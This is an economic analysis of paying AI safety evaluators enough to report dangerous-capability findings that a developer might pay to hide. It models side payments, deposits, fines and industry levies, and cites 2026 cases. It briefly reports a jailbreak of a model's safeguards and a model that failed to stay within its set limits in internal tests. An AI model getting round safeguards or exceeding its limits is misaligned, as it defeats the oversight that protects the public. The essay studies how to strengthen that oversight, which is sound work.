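A developer's stake in suppressing an adverse finding is the cost of reporting it minus the costs the developer expects if it stays hidden. Suppose that reporting a finding would cost $300 million. Suppose also that, if the finding is hidden, there is a 20% chance that an outsider discovers the danger after release and the developer loses $500 million by pulling the model, and a 1% chance that somebody uses the model to cause a disaster for which the developer has to pay $5 billion. These risks have expected costs of $100 million and $50 million, so the stake is $150 million. If the chance of discovery were 50%, the stake would be zero and the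 developer would have no reason to pay anybody to hide the finding.

Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AISI, several private organisations and its own teams attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. Three days after launch, the government had a report from Amazon's researchers describing a way round them. Paying one earlier tester to stay silent would have achieved very little. Jailbreaks are probably the easiest danger for outsiders to find, since any customer can look for one. Only a specialist can tell whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work, so that danger could stay hidden for much longer and the stake would be closer to the full loss.

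A developer can profit from hiding an adverse finding even temporarily. A flagship model that brings in an extra 15% earns about $870 million a month, so if the finding becomes public after three months, the developer has already earned $2.6 billion.

Liability for harm is the hardest part to estimate. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, reports a warning in Anthropic's filing that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. A developer can't lose more than it owns, and the worst disasters could cause far more damage than that. The possibility of one therefore reduces what the developer stands to lose from an adverse finding by much less than the harm the public would suffer.

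### What makes silence worth more

The 5% figure is based on the assumption that customers who can't have the new model will use an older one from the same company. If a rival has just released something better, they may leave, and then the developer loses the whole 11% instead of half. For Anthropic, this would more than double the cost of a month's delay, to about $640 million. Customers who leave may also stay away after the delayed model arrives.

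Anthropic's growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, which Mowshowitz partly attributes to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'. If falling behind reduces the growth of a company of Anthropic's size by five percentage points in one quarter, the company loses about $580 million in revenue that quarter, and a similar amount in each later quarter until it wins the customers back.

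The timing of a report also matters when a developer is raising money. OpenAI is raising up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes. If a report would cut that valuation by 5%, withholding the report would save the existing owners about $1 billion at the new investors' expense. The report might also keep investors away altogether, which is the danger for a company that loses more than $10 billion a quarter.

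Bad news costs a developer even more when it is preparing to list on the stock market. On 1 June, eleven days before the government's order, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted draft listing papers. *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, compares the company's predictions from before and after the order. The forecast for Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, but the estimated chance of a listing before late May 2027 fell from about 88% to about 78%, and the low end of the likely valuation fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. FutureSearch expected most of this damage to reverse if the government lifted the order, and afterwards estimated that half to three-quarters of it had.

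A small market in contracts tied to Anthropic's future share price also reacted, with the price falling 3.7%, according to *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*, a page on the news aggregator Feedbagel. For a company worth $1 trillion, that would be a loss of $37 billion, more than a hundred times the cost of a month's delay. This is poor evidence of what a developer stands to lose, because the open contracts totaled only $8.6 million and traders may have been more worried about the White House than about Fable. But if investors did react this way to adverse findings, the table would greatly understate the stake of a company about to go public.

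A stock market listing increases a developer's cost of hiding a danger, because investors who buy shares without knowing about the danger may sue once it comes out.

### Three releases in 2026

The Commerce Department based its decision on Claude Fable 5 on a finding by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Amazon had about $8 billion invested in Anthropic and had committed up to $25 billion more, according to Fortune (2026), so it had good financial reasons to keep quiet, and it doesn't seem to have needed a reward to speak up. But Amazon also competes with Anthropic in some areas and isn't a small evaluator that depends on Anthropic's goodwill.

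Anthropic didn't think the finding justified a suspension. It said that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Part of a developer's potential loss therefore depends on how the government reacts to a finding, regardless of the actual danger. If Anthropic is right, a minor finding took its best model off the market. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) puts the suspension at 18 days.

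Nobody has published the cost of the suspension. Hammond reports that it was largely why Anthropic's revenue growth "took a hit" in June, and that growth has since recovered. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July, so June's revenue was perhaps $4.7 billion. Applying the 5.5% to 18 days of that gives about $150 million. Even this may be too high, because many subscribers had Fable at no extra charge until 22 June. The estimate isn't an independent check on the $300 million, since the 5.5% comes from Fable's sales, but a slowdown that ended within weeks fits a loss of this size better than one in the billions. The suspension didn't hurt the listing much either. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected after the ban. However, the stake depends on what a developer expects at the time, and in mid-June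 Anthropic couldn't have known how this would turn out.

OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra on the basis of its own assessment. Axios reported in September that OpenAI had rated the model Critical for cyber risk, on its own scale, and would let only a small group of testers use its full hacking abilities. It put the rest of the model on sale. OpenAI hasn't said what the limits cost it. Mowshowitz calls Astra impressive and lists it among the reasons for Anthropic's difficult quarter, so the limits can't have ruined it commercially.

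**GPT-6.1 Astra.** Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October after the model didn't reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. OpenAI was again acting on its own finding. The cost of this decision hasn't been published either, but OpenAI's revenue gives a rough ceiling. EconoTimes reports that its revenue pace didn't grow in October or November and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. If that refers to revenue, the shortfall was about $1 billion a month. Over six months it would total $6 billion, a little more than the estimate for a cancelled flagship. Some of the shortfall must have other causes, including OpenAI's aggressive price cuts, and the projections may not have included revenue from the shelved model.

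### Would a developer that holds back its own model pay for silence?

OpenAI's two decisions count against premise 3. If OpenAI expected to lose more by releasing GPT-6.1 Astra than by shelving it, it would have had no reason to pay an evaluator to hide the same problem. In that case, OpenAI's stake in the finding was zero or negative, however much revenue it gave up.

This may not apply to many other findings. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and by September OpenAI knew that outsiders were watching for the next incident, so a dangerous model was unusually likely to be discovered after release. The public also hears about models that developers hold back, but not about findings they bury before a release that goes smoothly.

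A developer also loses less by holding back a model voluntarily than by doing so under orders. OpenAI chose the date, the explanation and which parts of its line-up to keep selling, and in October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model. A regulator acting on an outside report could take those choices away, as the Commerce Department did with Fable. A developer that intends to fix a problem might therefore still pay to keep the finding private until it has done so. It would gain only the difference between acting quietly and acting under orders, but that could be worth a lot in the month before a share sale.

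Anthropic's position in June suggests that the developer most tempted to suppress a finding is one that sincerely believes it is trivial. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but that this finding didn't justify a block. Nothing suggests that Anthropic tried to suppress it. But a developer with that belief expects little harm from hiding a finding and a large loss from reporting it, so its stake is close to the full loss. It could also tell itself that paying for silence harmed nobody.

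## Who could pay the reward, and what it would cost

Premise 4 is that nobody can or will pay an evaluator a reward as large as kΔ. A month's delay costs a developer roughly $300 million, and a cancelled flagship roughly $5 billion. If half of every dollar spent on a side payment is wasted (k = 0.5), the reward has to be $150 million for the delay and $2.5 billion for the cancellation.

People who call these sums unaffordable could mean that nobody has the money when the reward falls due, that the rewards cost too much on average, or that they cost society more than the concealment they prevent. A reward can be unaffordable in one of these senses but not in the others.

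### What evaluators live on now

METR is funded by donations from foundations and individuals. It accepts free computing from AI companies but no money, and it turns down donations from people who work at frontier developers. It also receives public funding from the UK's AISI and earns a small part of its income by advising the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models.

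METR's spending is small next to the rewards. Impala's non-profit database page, *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, puts METR's 2025 operating budget at around $8.2 million, which is only a rough guide. METR told donors in its *November 2025 progress report* that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Donors then committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates* page, though that money may have to last several years. A $150 million reward is more than twice those commitments and about 18 times the 2025 budget. METR had 30 people in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, so an equal split of the reward would give each of them $5 million.

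Apollo Research started out similarly. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* describes an early grant of about $2.2 million. In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and Apollo Research (2026) announced a first round of investment without giving the amount. Donors still pay for part of its research and governance work. Apollo says it ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025 and that the market for its evaluations is growing quickly. It is also building monitoring tools to sell to companies at the frontier of AI agents, so some of the developers it tests may become its customers, if they aren't already.

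Taxpayers fund the government evaluators, which depend on developers for access but not for income. The British government launched AISI's predecessor in 2023 with £100 million, and the US Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute that became CAISI. The EU AI Office draws on the European Commission's budget. The British and American figures are old, and neither budget was meant to cover rewards. A single $150 million reward would exceed either starting sum.

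Philanthropists would also struggle to pay the reward. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million gift in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, to Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks trends in AI. That is a large grant for this field, but less than a sixth of the smaller reward.

A national government could afford the reward. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, and $2.5 billion is about 0.04% of that. So premise 4 is false if it means that nobody could find the money. It is less certain that a government would pay. A politician would have to defend giving $2.5 billion to a team the size of a school's staff, perhaps for a finding that the developer calls trivial, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The government would also have the transcripts by then, so it would have little to gain by paying.

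An evaluator that doubts the principal will pay needs a larger promise. If it thinks it has only a 50% chance of collecting, a promised $150 million is worth $75 million to it, less than a side payment worth $80 million. The principal would have to promise $300 million for the reward to be worth $150 million to the evaluator. A principal can avoid having to promise more by putting the money in a separate fund before the tests begin and letting somebody else, such as a court, decide whether a finding qualifies.

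Governments would also find it hard to reward their own testers. They don't give civil servants nine-figure bonuses, and a larger budget for AISI would do little for the individual tester who holds the transcripts. The reward for testers at AISI and CAISI would have to take a form that no civil service now uses.

### One finding in twenty evaluations

The principal pays the reward only when an evaluator reports an adverse finding, so the average cost of an evaluation is the finding rate times the reward, or πkΔ. If one evaluation in twenty finds a problem serious enough to delay a release, the average cost is $7.5 million for the smaller stake and $125 million for the larger one.

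| Stake | Reward | Average cost at π = 1% | At π = 5% | At π = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $150 million | $1.5 million | $7.5 million | $30 million |
| $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $25 million | $125 million | $500 million |

The 5% rate is an assumption, and the real rate depends heavily on what counts as a finding. If every jailbreak earned a reward, the principal might pay at almost every evaluation. To keep the average payout down, the principal has to reserve the reward for findings that would delay a release, which are also the ones a developer would pay a lot to hide.

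Even an average reward of $7.5 million is a lot compared with the cost of testing. In a pilot with OpenAI that Apollo Research described in November 2026, six evaluators worked for four months. If each costs $300,000 a year, the pilot cost about $600,000 in staff time, less than a tenth of the average reward. The $7.5 million is also nearly as much as METR spent in 2025.

Blocking deals made before the tests raises the reward to kΔ + c/π but costs the principal little more on average. If the evaluator would save $600,000 by not testing properly (c) and the reward is paid in 5% of evaluations (π), the reward rises by $12 million but the average payment rises by only $600,000. The average payment rises by c whatever π is, and the principal would have to pay roughly that much for honest testing anyway.

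A principal also has to plan for years with more findings than expected. Suppose it commissions 40 evaluations a year, each with a stake of $300 million and a 5% chance of a finding. On average it would pay for two findings a year at $150 million each, or $300 million in total. In about one year in twenty, there would be five or more findings, and the bill would be at least $750 million. A $600 million fund would be enough in the other nineteen years. With stakes of $5 billion, the fund would need $10 billion. Most of the money would stay in the fund and earn interest, so the cost would be less than the size of the fund, but somebody would have to provide the full amount upfront.

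An insurance company could take over this risk. The principal would pay a premium of a little over $7.5 million per evaluation, and the insurer would pay the $150 million when a finding came in. The trouble is that the insurer would then want silence as well. If the evaluator hides the finding, the developer saves Δ and the insurer saves R, so together they could spend up to Δ + R on a side payment. The reward would have to satisfy R ≥ k(Δ + R), which rearranges to:

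R ≥ kΔ / (1 − k)

If k is 0.5, the reward doubles from $150 million to $300 million. A reputable insurer would probably never join such a deal, but the same arithmetic applies to anyone who has to pay the reward and can quietly influence the evaluator, including an official whose department would have to fund it.

### Charging the evaluator for the chance

The average cost could in theory be zero, because the principal can create the gap of kΔ between reporting and silence by paying less for silence as well as by paying more for findings. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* uses this in Proposition 3 to show that the principal can prevent collusion at no extra cost if the supervisor is *risk-neutral*, meaning that it cares only about its average income. To such a supervisor, a certain $7.5 million is as good as a 5% chance of $150 million.

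Suppose an evaluator normally charges $1 million for a test. The principal could ask it to pay a nonrefundable $7.5 million before starting, in return for a $150 million reward if it reports an adverse finding.

| | No finding (95%) | Reported finding (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee plus reward | +$1 million | +$151 million | +$8.5 million |
| Fee plus reward, minus deposit | −$6.5 million | +$143.5 million | +$1 million |

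With the deposit, the evaluator's average income equals its normal fee, so it should be willing to take the job. It still gains $150 million by reporting, so a side payment still fails. The principal receives $7.5 million per evaluation and pays out the same amount on average. If the evaluator tests many models, a lower salary could replace the deposit, because the principal could deduct a little from the evaluator's pay for each model.

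A deposit also gives the evaluator a strong reason to search thoroughly. But the evaluator would lose $6.5 million on every harmless model, so it would be tempted to read ambiguous results as dangerous. Hard evidence limits this temptation only where the finding doesn't depend on judgement. An evaluator that could choose its jobs would accept only the models it already suspected, and the safest-looking models might go untested.

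### Why a small non-profit can't take the bet

If METR put all of its $71 million in new commitments into deposits, ten evaluations in a row without a finding would cost it $65 million, and it couldn't afford the eleventh. With a finding rate of 5%, the chance of ten clean results in a row is about 60%, so METR would most likely run out of money before earning a single reward. For a $5 billion stake, the deposit would be $125 million, which METR couldn't pay even once.

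Under *limited liability*, a party can't lose more than it owns. This sets a minimum on what the evaluator earns when it finds nothing, and the principal has to cover the difference. If the evaluator can put down a deposit of only $1 million per test, the principal's average cost falls from $7.5 million to $6.5 million. For the larger stake, the same deposit barely changes the cost.

An evaluator that could afford the deposit might still refuse it, because most people and organisations dislike large gambles. If an organisation has $20 million in reserves and values each doubling of its wealth equally, a common textbook assumption about attitudes to risk, it would pay only about $2.1 million for a 5% chance of $150 million. The principal would then recover about $2.1 million per evaluation instead of $7.5 million. A non-profit's donors might object even to that, since they gave the money for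 research.

An evaluator's fear of loss doesn't change how large the reward must be, because once it has the transcripts, it is choosing between a reward and a side payment that are both certain. That fear does raise the principal's average cost, because it stops the principal from recovering the reward from the evaluator in advance.

Timing can also rule out a deposit. In Laffont and Tirole's model, everyone learns the facts before Congress writes the contracts, so an agency that already knows it has found nothing won't accept less than its ordinary pay. They note that if everyone signed complete contracts beforehand, the agency would expect to earn no more than its ordinary pay, unless a rule limited how much it could lose. An AI evaluator that has never seen a model can agree to risk a deposit on what it finds, but one with long-standing access, like METR's at Anthropic, may know a good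 deal about the model before any regulator offers a contract. An evaluator that can withdraw halfway through and reclaim its deposit will also do so whenever the early results look clean.

Outside investors could put up the deposit, and Apollo, as a company, can now raise money in a way that METR can't. But investors who put up $7.5 million will want the $150 million reward. The more of it they take, the less the testers lose by hiding the finding, until the testers are back on something like a flat wage. The investors would then need to watch the testers, which is the problem the reward was meant to solve.

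### A supervisor that can't stand any loss

Tirole's Proposition 4 deals with the opposite extreme, a supervisor so cautious that it judges a contract by the lowest pay it could bring. Such a supervisor wouldn't give up one dollar of base pay for a chance of $150 million, so the principal can't recover any of the reward through a deposit or a lower salary. Tirole finds that the supervisor then passes on only evidence that favors the worker.

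The principal tolerates this because, in Tirole's setting, evidence against the worker isn't worth what it would cost. The principal wants that evidence so that it can pay the worker less. But a dollar of side payment there is worth a full dollar to the supervisor, so the reward for reporting the evidence has to be as large as the worker's whole stake. The principal would give the supervisor everything it saved on the worker and gain nothing.

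A regulator, by contrast, wants an adverse finding to keep people from being hurt. The harm a model could do has no fixed relation to the developer's stake and may be many times larger, so paying $150 million for a finding can make sense even if the evaluator puts down no money. Proposition 4 still applies in one respect. A cautious evaluator who is promised no reward has no reason to report bad news that the developer would pay to hide. Most small non-profits are probably more like this evaluator than like the supervisor in Proposition 3.

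### What the reward costs the public

If a government pays METR $150 million, the money is a transfer, so society as a whole still has it. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress cares about the agency's income as well as the taxpayers', so extra pay for the agency costs society only what it costs to raise the money.

That cost exists because taxes change behaviour. A tax on wages, for example, leads some people to work less, and nobody receives the output that is lost. US estimates from the 1980s put this loss at about 30 cents for each dollar raised. At that rate, a $150 million reward costs taxpayers $195 million, of which the evaluator receives $150 million and society loses the other $45 million. Averaged over twenty evaluations, the loss to society is $2.25 million each. For the $2.5 billion reward, it is $750 million when the reward falls due, or an average of $37.5 million per evaluation.

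These figures are less than a third of the budget cost, and a finance ministry and an economist could reasonably disagree about which to use. The ministry has other uses for the money and may care little that METR, a non-profit in California, gains it. Laffont and Tirole's method counts a dollar to METR the same as a dollar to a taxpayer. Some voters would reject that, especially if the dollar went to a tester who was already well paid.

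If a foundation pays a reward to a non-profit evaluator, the money will probably fund more testing, which is what the foundation wanted anyway. The foundation mainly loses the power to choose which group gets the money. But more money doesn't automatically lead to more testing. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organization had struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. A sudden $150 million might go unspent for years.

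Large rewards meant to stop bribery also create a reason for extortion, as Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006) point out in *Allowing the lesser of two evils*. An evaluator who stands to earn $150 million from an adverse report can threaten to write one unless the developer pays. The threat works only if the evidence is ambiguous. In Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun's model, the principal may tolerate bribery but never extortion, because extortion punishes those who behaved well, while a bribe at least takes money from those who behaved badly. A developer that spends $250 million hiding a dangerous capability has some reason to be more careful next time, but the public is still exposed to the model it has just released.

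### Paying people who were honest anyway

Most of the reward money would go to evaluators who would have reported their findings anyway. If 95% of evaluators would refuse any side payment, they would report nineteen out of twenty adverse findings without a reward. The principal can't tell which evaluator would accept a side payment, so it has to promise the reward to all of them. At $150 million each, it would pay $3 billion to get one more finding reported.

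*On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) compares the cost of rewarding honest auditors with the cost of allowing collusion. Punishment deters a manager less when the auditor might be dishonest, but allowing some collusion can still be better than paying the rewards.

They also find that allowing collusion is always best if the punishment is high enough. This is probably because tolerating a few bribes costs little, while preventing them gets more expensive as punishments rise. If 5% of auditors take bribes, the principal can restore the original deterrent by making the punishment about 5% heavier, which costs it very little. To prevent collusion, however, the principal must reward auditors enough that they refuse bribes. A manager who faces a heavier punishment will pay more to escape it, so the auditor's reward must rise too. At some point it is cheaper to let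 a few auditors take bribes and severely punish the cheats the others catch.

The same trade-off gives a break-even point for AI. Let h be the share of honest evaluators, and let the harm be the expected damage to the public from one hidden finding, minus whatever good the model would do if its developer released it anyway. If society loses 30 cents per dollar of reward, rewards are worth paying when:

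harm ≥ 0.3R / (1 − h)

If 95% of evaluators are honest, the harm has to reach $900 million to justify a $150 million reward and $15 billion to justify a $2.5 billion reward. The larger the share of honest evaluators, the harder rewards are to justify.

| Share of honest evaluators | Break-even harm, $300 million stake | Break-even harm, $5 billion stake |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $90 million | $1.5 billion |
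| 95% | $900 million | $15 billion |
| 99% | $4.5 billion | $75 billion |

A finance ministry that counts the whole reward as a cost would multiply these numbers by a little over three, giving break-even harms of $3 billion and $50 billion at 95%.

Harm on this scale is plausible for the most serious findings. If a hidden capability creates a 1% chance of a disaster that costs the public $100 billion, the expected harm is $1 billion. That barely justifies a $150 million reward on the economist's count, but not on the ministry's, and it falls far short of justifying $2.5 billion. But a finding bad enough to cancel a flagship is probably also more dangerous, and at a 15% chance of the same disaster the larger reward would break even. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, so the table is mainly useful for showing how much the results depend on them.

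### When the harm falls on outsiders

Kofman and Lawarrée's case for tolerating collusion depends on the principal being able to make up for a few corrupt audits by punishing more heavily in the rest. That suits a company whose manager pads the accounts, because the loss from one corrupt audit is limited and the threat of punishment keeps most managers honest. It suits AI less well, because if an evaluator hides that a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, a heavier fine on the next developer doesn't help the people the first model hurts.

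Punishment also works only on people who can respond to it. Heavier penalties can't change a finished model, though they may make the developer more careful with the next one. They may also make the developer more eager to buy silence about the finished model, and they don't remove the 5% of evaluators who would sell it. If there are 40 evaluations a year, 5% of them produce a finding, and 5% of evaluators would sell their silence, the public should expect one finding to be hidden this way every ten years. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the evaluator found.

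Allowing collusion is best only if the punishment is also high, and limited liability caps that punishment at what the developer owns. A principal that doesn't bear the harm, such as a funder with a fixed budget or a government that expects the damage to happen abroad, will spend less on rewards and tolerate more silence from evaluators than the people at risk would choose.

The assumed 95% may also be too high for the evaluators who get hired. Developers usually choose who tests their models, so a developer with something to hide would look for the one evaluator in twenty that might cooperate. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. If a developer could find a corruptible evaluator half the time and always hired the one it found, more than half of the evaluators it hired would be corruptible. The break-even harm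 for a $300 million stake would then fall from $900 million to less than $90 million.

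## Paying the reward out of fines, levies and deposits

A government unwilling to pay a $150 million reward could charge it to the developer. Anthropic's cash alone would cover such a reward hundreds of times over. US law already works similarly when a company cheats investors or the government. The company pays a penalty, and the person who reported it gets a share. If developers paid for findings this way, the party with the most to lose from an honest report would fund the reward, and premise 4 would look much weaker.

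The difficulty is that a developer that pays only when the evaluator reports a finding has one more reason to want silence.

### Larger fines, larger bribes

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) models shareholders who rely on an auditor to check a better-informed manager. The auditor is useful only if the manager has a lot to lose from a bad report. But a heavier punishment raises the bribe the manager may offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. The shareholders therefore do best to stop short of maximum deterrence, even if they could punish the manager without limit.

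The same thing happens to the condition on the reward. Suppose an adverse finding triggers a fine G, and the evaluator receives a share α (alpha) of it. Silence now saves the developer the fine as well as its original stake, so the evaluator's share has to satisfy:

αG ≥ k(G + Δ)

If α is larger than k, this rearranges to G ≥ kΔ/(α − k). Each extra dollar of fine adds α dollars to the evaluator's reward and k dollars to the bribe the developer can deliver for silence. If k is larger than α, raising the fine makes bribery easier.

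If the evaluator receives 30% of the fine, the top of the range in the main US schemes, and 80 cents of every dollar spent on a side payment is wasted (k = 0.2), then a stake of $300 million requires a fine of at least $600 million. At that fine, the evaluator earns $180 million, which is also the most a developer could deliver to avoid losing the stake and the fine, $900 million in total. Without the fine, a reward of $60 million would have been enough, so funding the reward from a fine triples the reward needed.

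| Fine | Evaluator's 30% share | Most the developer can deliver, k = 0.2 | Most the developer can deliver, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $60 million | $150 million |
| $300 million | $90 million | $120 million | $300 million |
| $600 million | $180 million | $180 million | $450 million |
| $1 billion | $300 million | $260 million | $650 million |
| $3 billion | $900 million | $660 million | $1.65 billion |

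At k = 0.5, no fine is large enough to make the reward collusion-proof, and the shortfall grows with the fine. Even at k = 0.2, if a developer stood to lose $5 billion from cancelling a flagship model, the fine would have to be $10 billion, about a seventh of annual revenue for a developer that earns $70 billion a year.

The fine can be smaller if the evaluator receives a larger share of it. If the evaluator received the whole fine, $75 million would be enough at k = 0.2 and $300 million at k = 0.5. The $300 million matches the reward needed when an insurer pays, because in both cases a quiet deal saves the reward as well as the stake. The developer can therefore fund its own evaluator's reward, but only if the law gives the evaluator most of a very large fine. At k = 0.5, for example, the evaluator would need 75% of a $600 million fine.

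### How informers get paid now

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, runs the best-known American scheme. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), an informer whose tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The awards come from a fund financed entirely by securities law violators. The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal year 2025. The next year it awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026).

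Those are large sums for individuals, and one award in April 2026 was more than $50 million, according to Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026). But the $180 million reward in the example is more than the SEC awarded to all 65 people combined. The $600 million fine is more than half of the $1.095 billion in total monetary relief that the SEC obtained in fiscal 2026, and well above the $343 million in civil penalties included in that total.

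Three features of the SEC's scheme would weaken it as protection against paid silence:

- The share can be as low as 10%. The SEC presumes that it will pay 30% only where the award is unlikely to exceed $5 million, so an evaluator with a nine-figure finding couldn't count on it. At a 10% share, no fine works unless k is below 0.1.
- The SEC pays only out of what it collects. In September 2025 it recognised a whistleblower who had identified key witnesses and saved its staff a lot of time, but it paid nothing because it had collected nothing.
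- It rejects claims from people who come forward only after the SEC or another listed authority has asked them about the matter. An evaluator whose job is to report to a regulator is nearly always answering such a request.

The False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the US government, pays out on a larger scale. A private person can sue on the government's behalf, and a company that knowingly made false claims owes three times the damage plus penalties. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports that the whistleblower's share is usually 15% to 30% and that whistleblowers' suits accounted for more than $5.3 billion of that year's total. The total overstates what the government has received because it includes judgments still on appeal, such as $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's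 *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*.

Even so, 15% of $5.3 billion is about $800 million, so the US government is evidently willing to pay informers very large sums when the money comes from someone else's misconduct. This is evidence against the part of premise 4 about political will.

The Act might apply to AI directly if a developer knowingly hid a danger while selling a model to a federal agency. If a court counted the whole price of a $200 million contract as damage, tripling it would give the $600 million in the example. But few releases involve a government contract that large, and a court might decide that the damage was much smaller than the price.

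### What AI whistleblowers would get

The main federal proposal for AI whistleblowers, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, offers no reward. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in 2025, and it was still a bill in July 2026. It would forbid employers to punish people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations, and somebody who lost a job for reporting could get it back with double the lost pay. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that the bill contains no monetary awards because Congress usually adds them when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it hasn't done for AI.

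This protection wouldn't reach most outside evaluators either. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that the bill covers a company's employees and independent contractors, while researchers at an evaluation organisation often work under a partnership with the developer and have no contract of their own with it. They propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This change would make reporting less risky, but the evaluator would still gain nothing from it to offset a side payment.

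Other routes are narrower. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has sections on independent audits and on retaliation against whistleblowers. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already protects some of a developer's safety staff from retaliation. The SEC's whistleblower awards could also apply to AI if a developer misled investors, which matters more now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. However, an evaluator could claim an award only if the SEC had a securities case to bring, no matter how dangerous the model was.

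### A dangerous model is not an offence

All of these awards require someone to have broken a law, and building a model with a dangerous capability isn't in itself illegal. The report that led the government to take Fable 5 off the market didn't accuse Anthropic of an offence, so there was no fine to share.

Legislators could create an offence, but an evaluator that tests a model before release finds the danger before any customer has used the model. A developer that responds by holding the model back has done what the public would want. If the finding itself triggered a $600 million fine, the developer would be penalised for using a competent tester. It could avoid the fine by choosing a weaker tester or, where testing is voluntary, by not submitting the model.

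A fine makes more sense for conduct that the developer controls, such as skipping tests it promised to run, lying to a regulator, or releasing a model after an adverse report. Economic theory gives this distinction some support. In *Bribery vs. extortion*, a later version of their paper on the two crimes, Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008) note that without limits on liability a principal could combine infinite punishment for shirking with a large reward for proof of it, and that, as in Kessler's model, nobody would ever pay the penalty or collect the reward.

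Kofman and Lawarrée's result for unlimited punishment is less hopeful, probably because their auditor's evidence is imperfect and their manager has private information about the company. A threat can't change that information, just as it can't change a finished model.

Rewards paid out of misconduct fines would not cover the most worrying case, because a careful developer can build a dangerous model without breaking any rule. The developer could pay the evaluator to hide the danger, and there would be no fine to fund a reward for reporting it.

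### What the fines could raise

Even when there is a violation, US fines for AI developers are far smaller than the stake. The table applies each maximum fine to a developer with $70 billion in annual revenue and shows whether 30% of that fine would exceed a side payment at k = 0.2 and a stake of $300 million.

| Law or proposal | Ceiling | Largest fine | 30% share | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
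| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $2.1 billion | $630 million | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $300,000 | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million | $900,000 | No |
| Gitau and colleagues' proposal, for retaliation only | 1% of worldwide revenue per violation | $700 million | $210 million | Yes |

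The 30% share is hypothetical in every row. None of the three laws gives informers part of the fine, and New York's law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. California's law penalizes failures such as not publishing a safety framework, not following it, or not reporting a serious incident. A developer would have to commit about 600 violations at once to reach the fine in the example. Gitau and colleagues consider state civil penalties "wholly insufficient deterrents" for companies with this much money.

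The EU's maximum fine could in principle fund the reward needed when a release is delayed by a month, but not when a flagship model is cancelled. The maximum depends on the previous year's turnover, which may be far below a fast-growing developer's current revenue. A developer that took in $15 billion last year would face at most $450 million, less than the $600 million required. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum, and an evaluator deciding whether to report would have to guess the size of the fine.

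### Charging every developer in advance

An industry levy avoids most of these problems. Each frontier developer would pay a small percentage of its revenue into a fund every year, whatever the evaluators reported, and the fund would pay the rewards. A report would then cost the developer no more than it does now, so the stake would stay at $300 million and, at k = 0.5, the reward would stay at $150 million.

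The industry could afford this. Forty evaluations a year with a 5% finding rate would cost an average of $300 million in rewards, about 0.25% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined current annualized revenue of nearly $120 billion. If every stake were $5 billion, the average would be $5 billion a year, or more than 4% of their revenue. That would be a heavy levy, but most evaluations don't involve a flagship model whose release a single finding could cancel.

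The details of the levy matter, because a developer must not save money when its own evaluator stays silent. If developers had to refill the fund after each reward, a developer that paid a fraction m of the refill would save mR through silence, and the reward would have to rise:

R ≥ kΔ / (1 − km)

With five developers paying equally and k = 0.5, the reward rises only from $150 million to about $167 million. With a single developer, the reward would be $300 million, the same as when the developer pays the whole fine to the evaluator. Returning unspent money to the developers would have the same effect as asking them to refill the fund, so any surplus should stay in the fund or pay for more testing.

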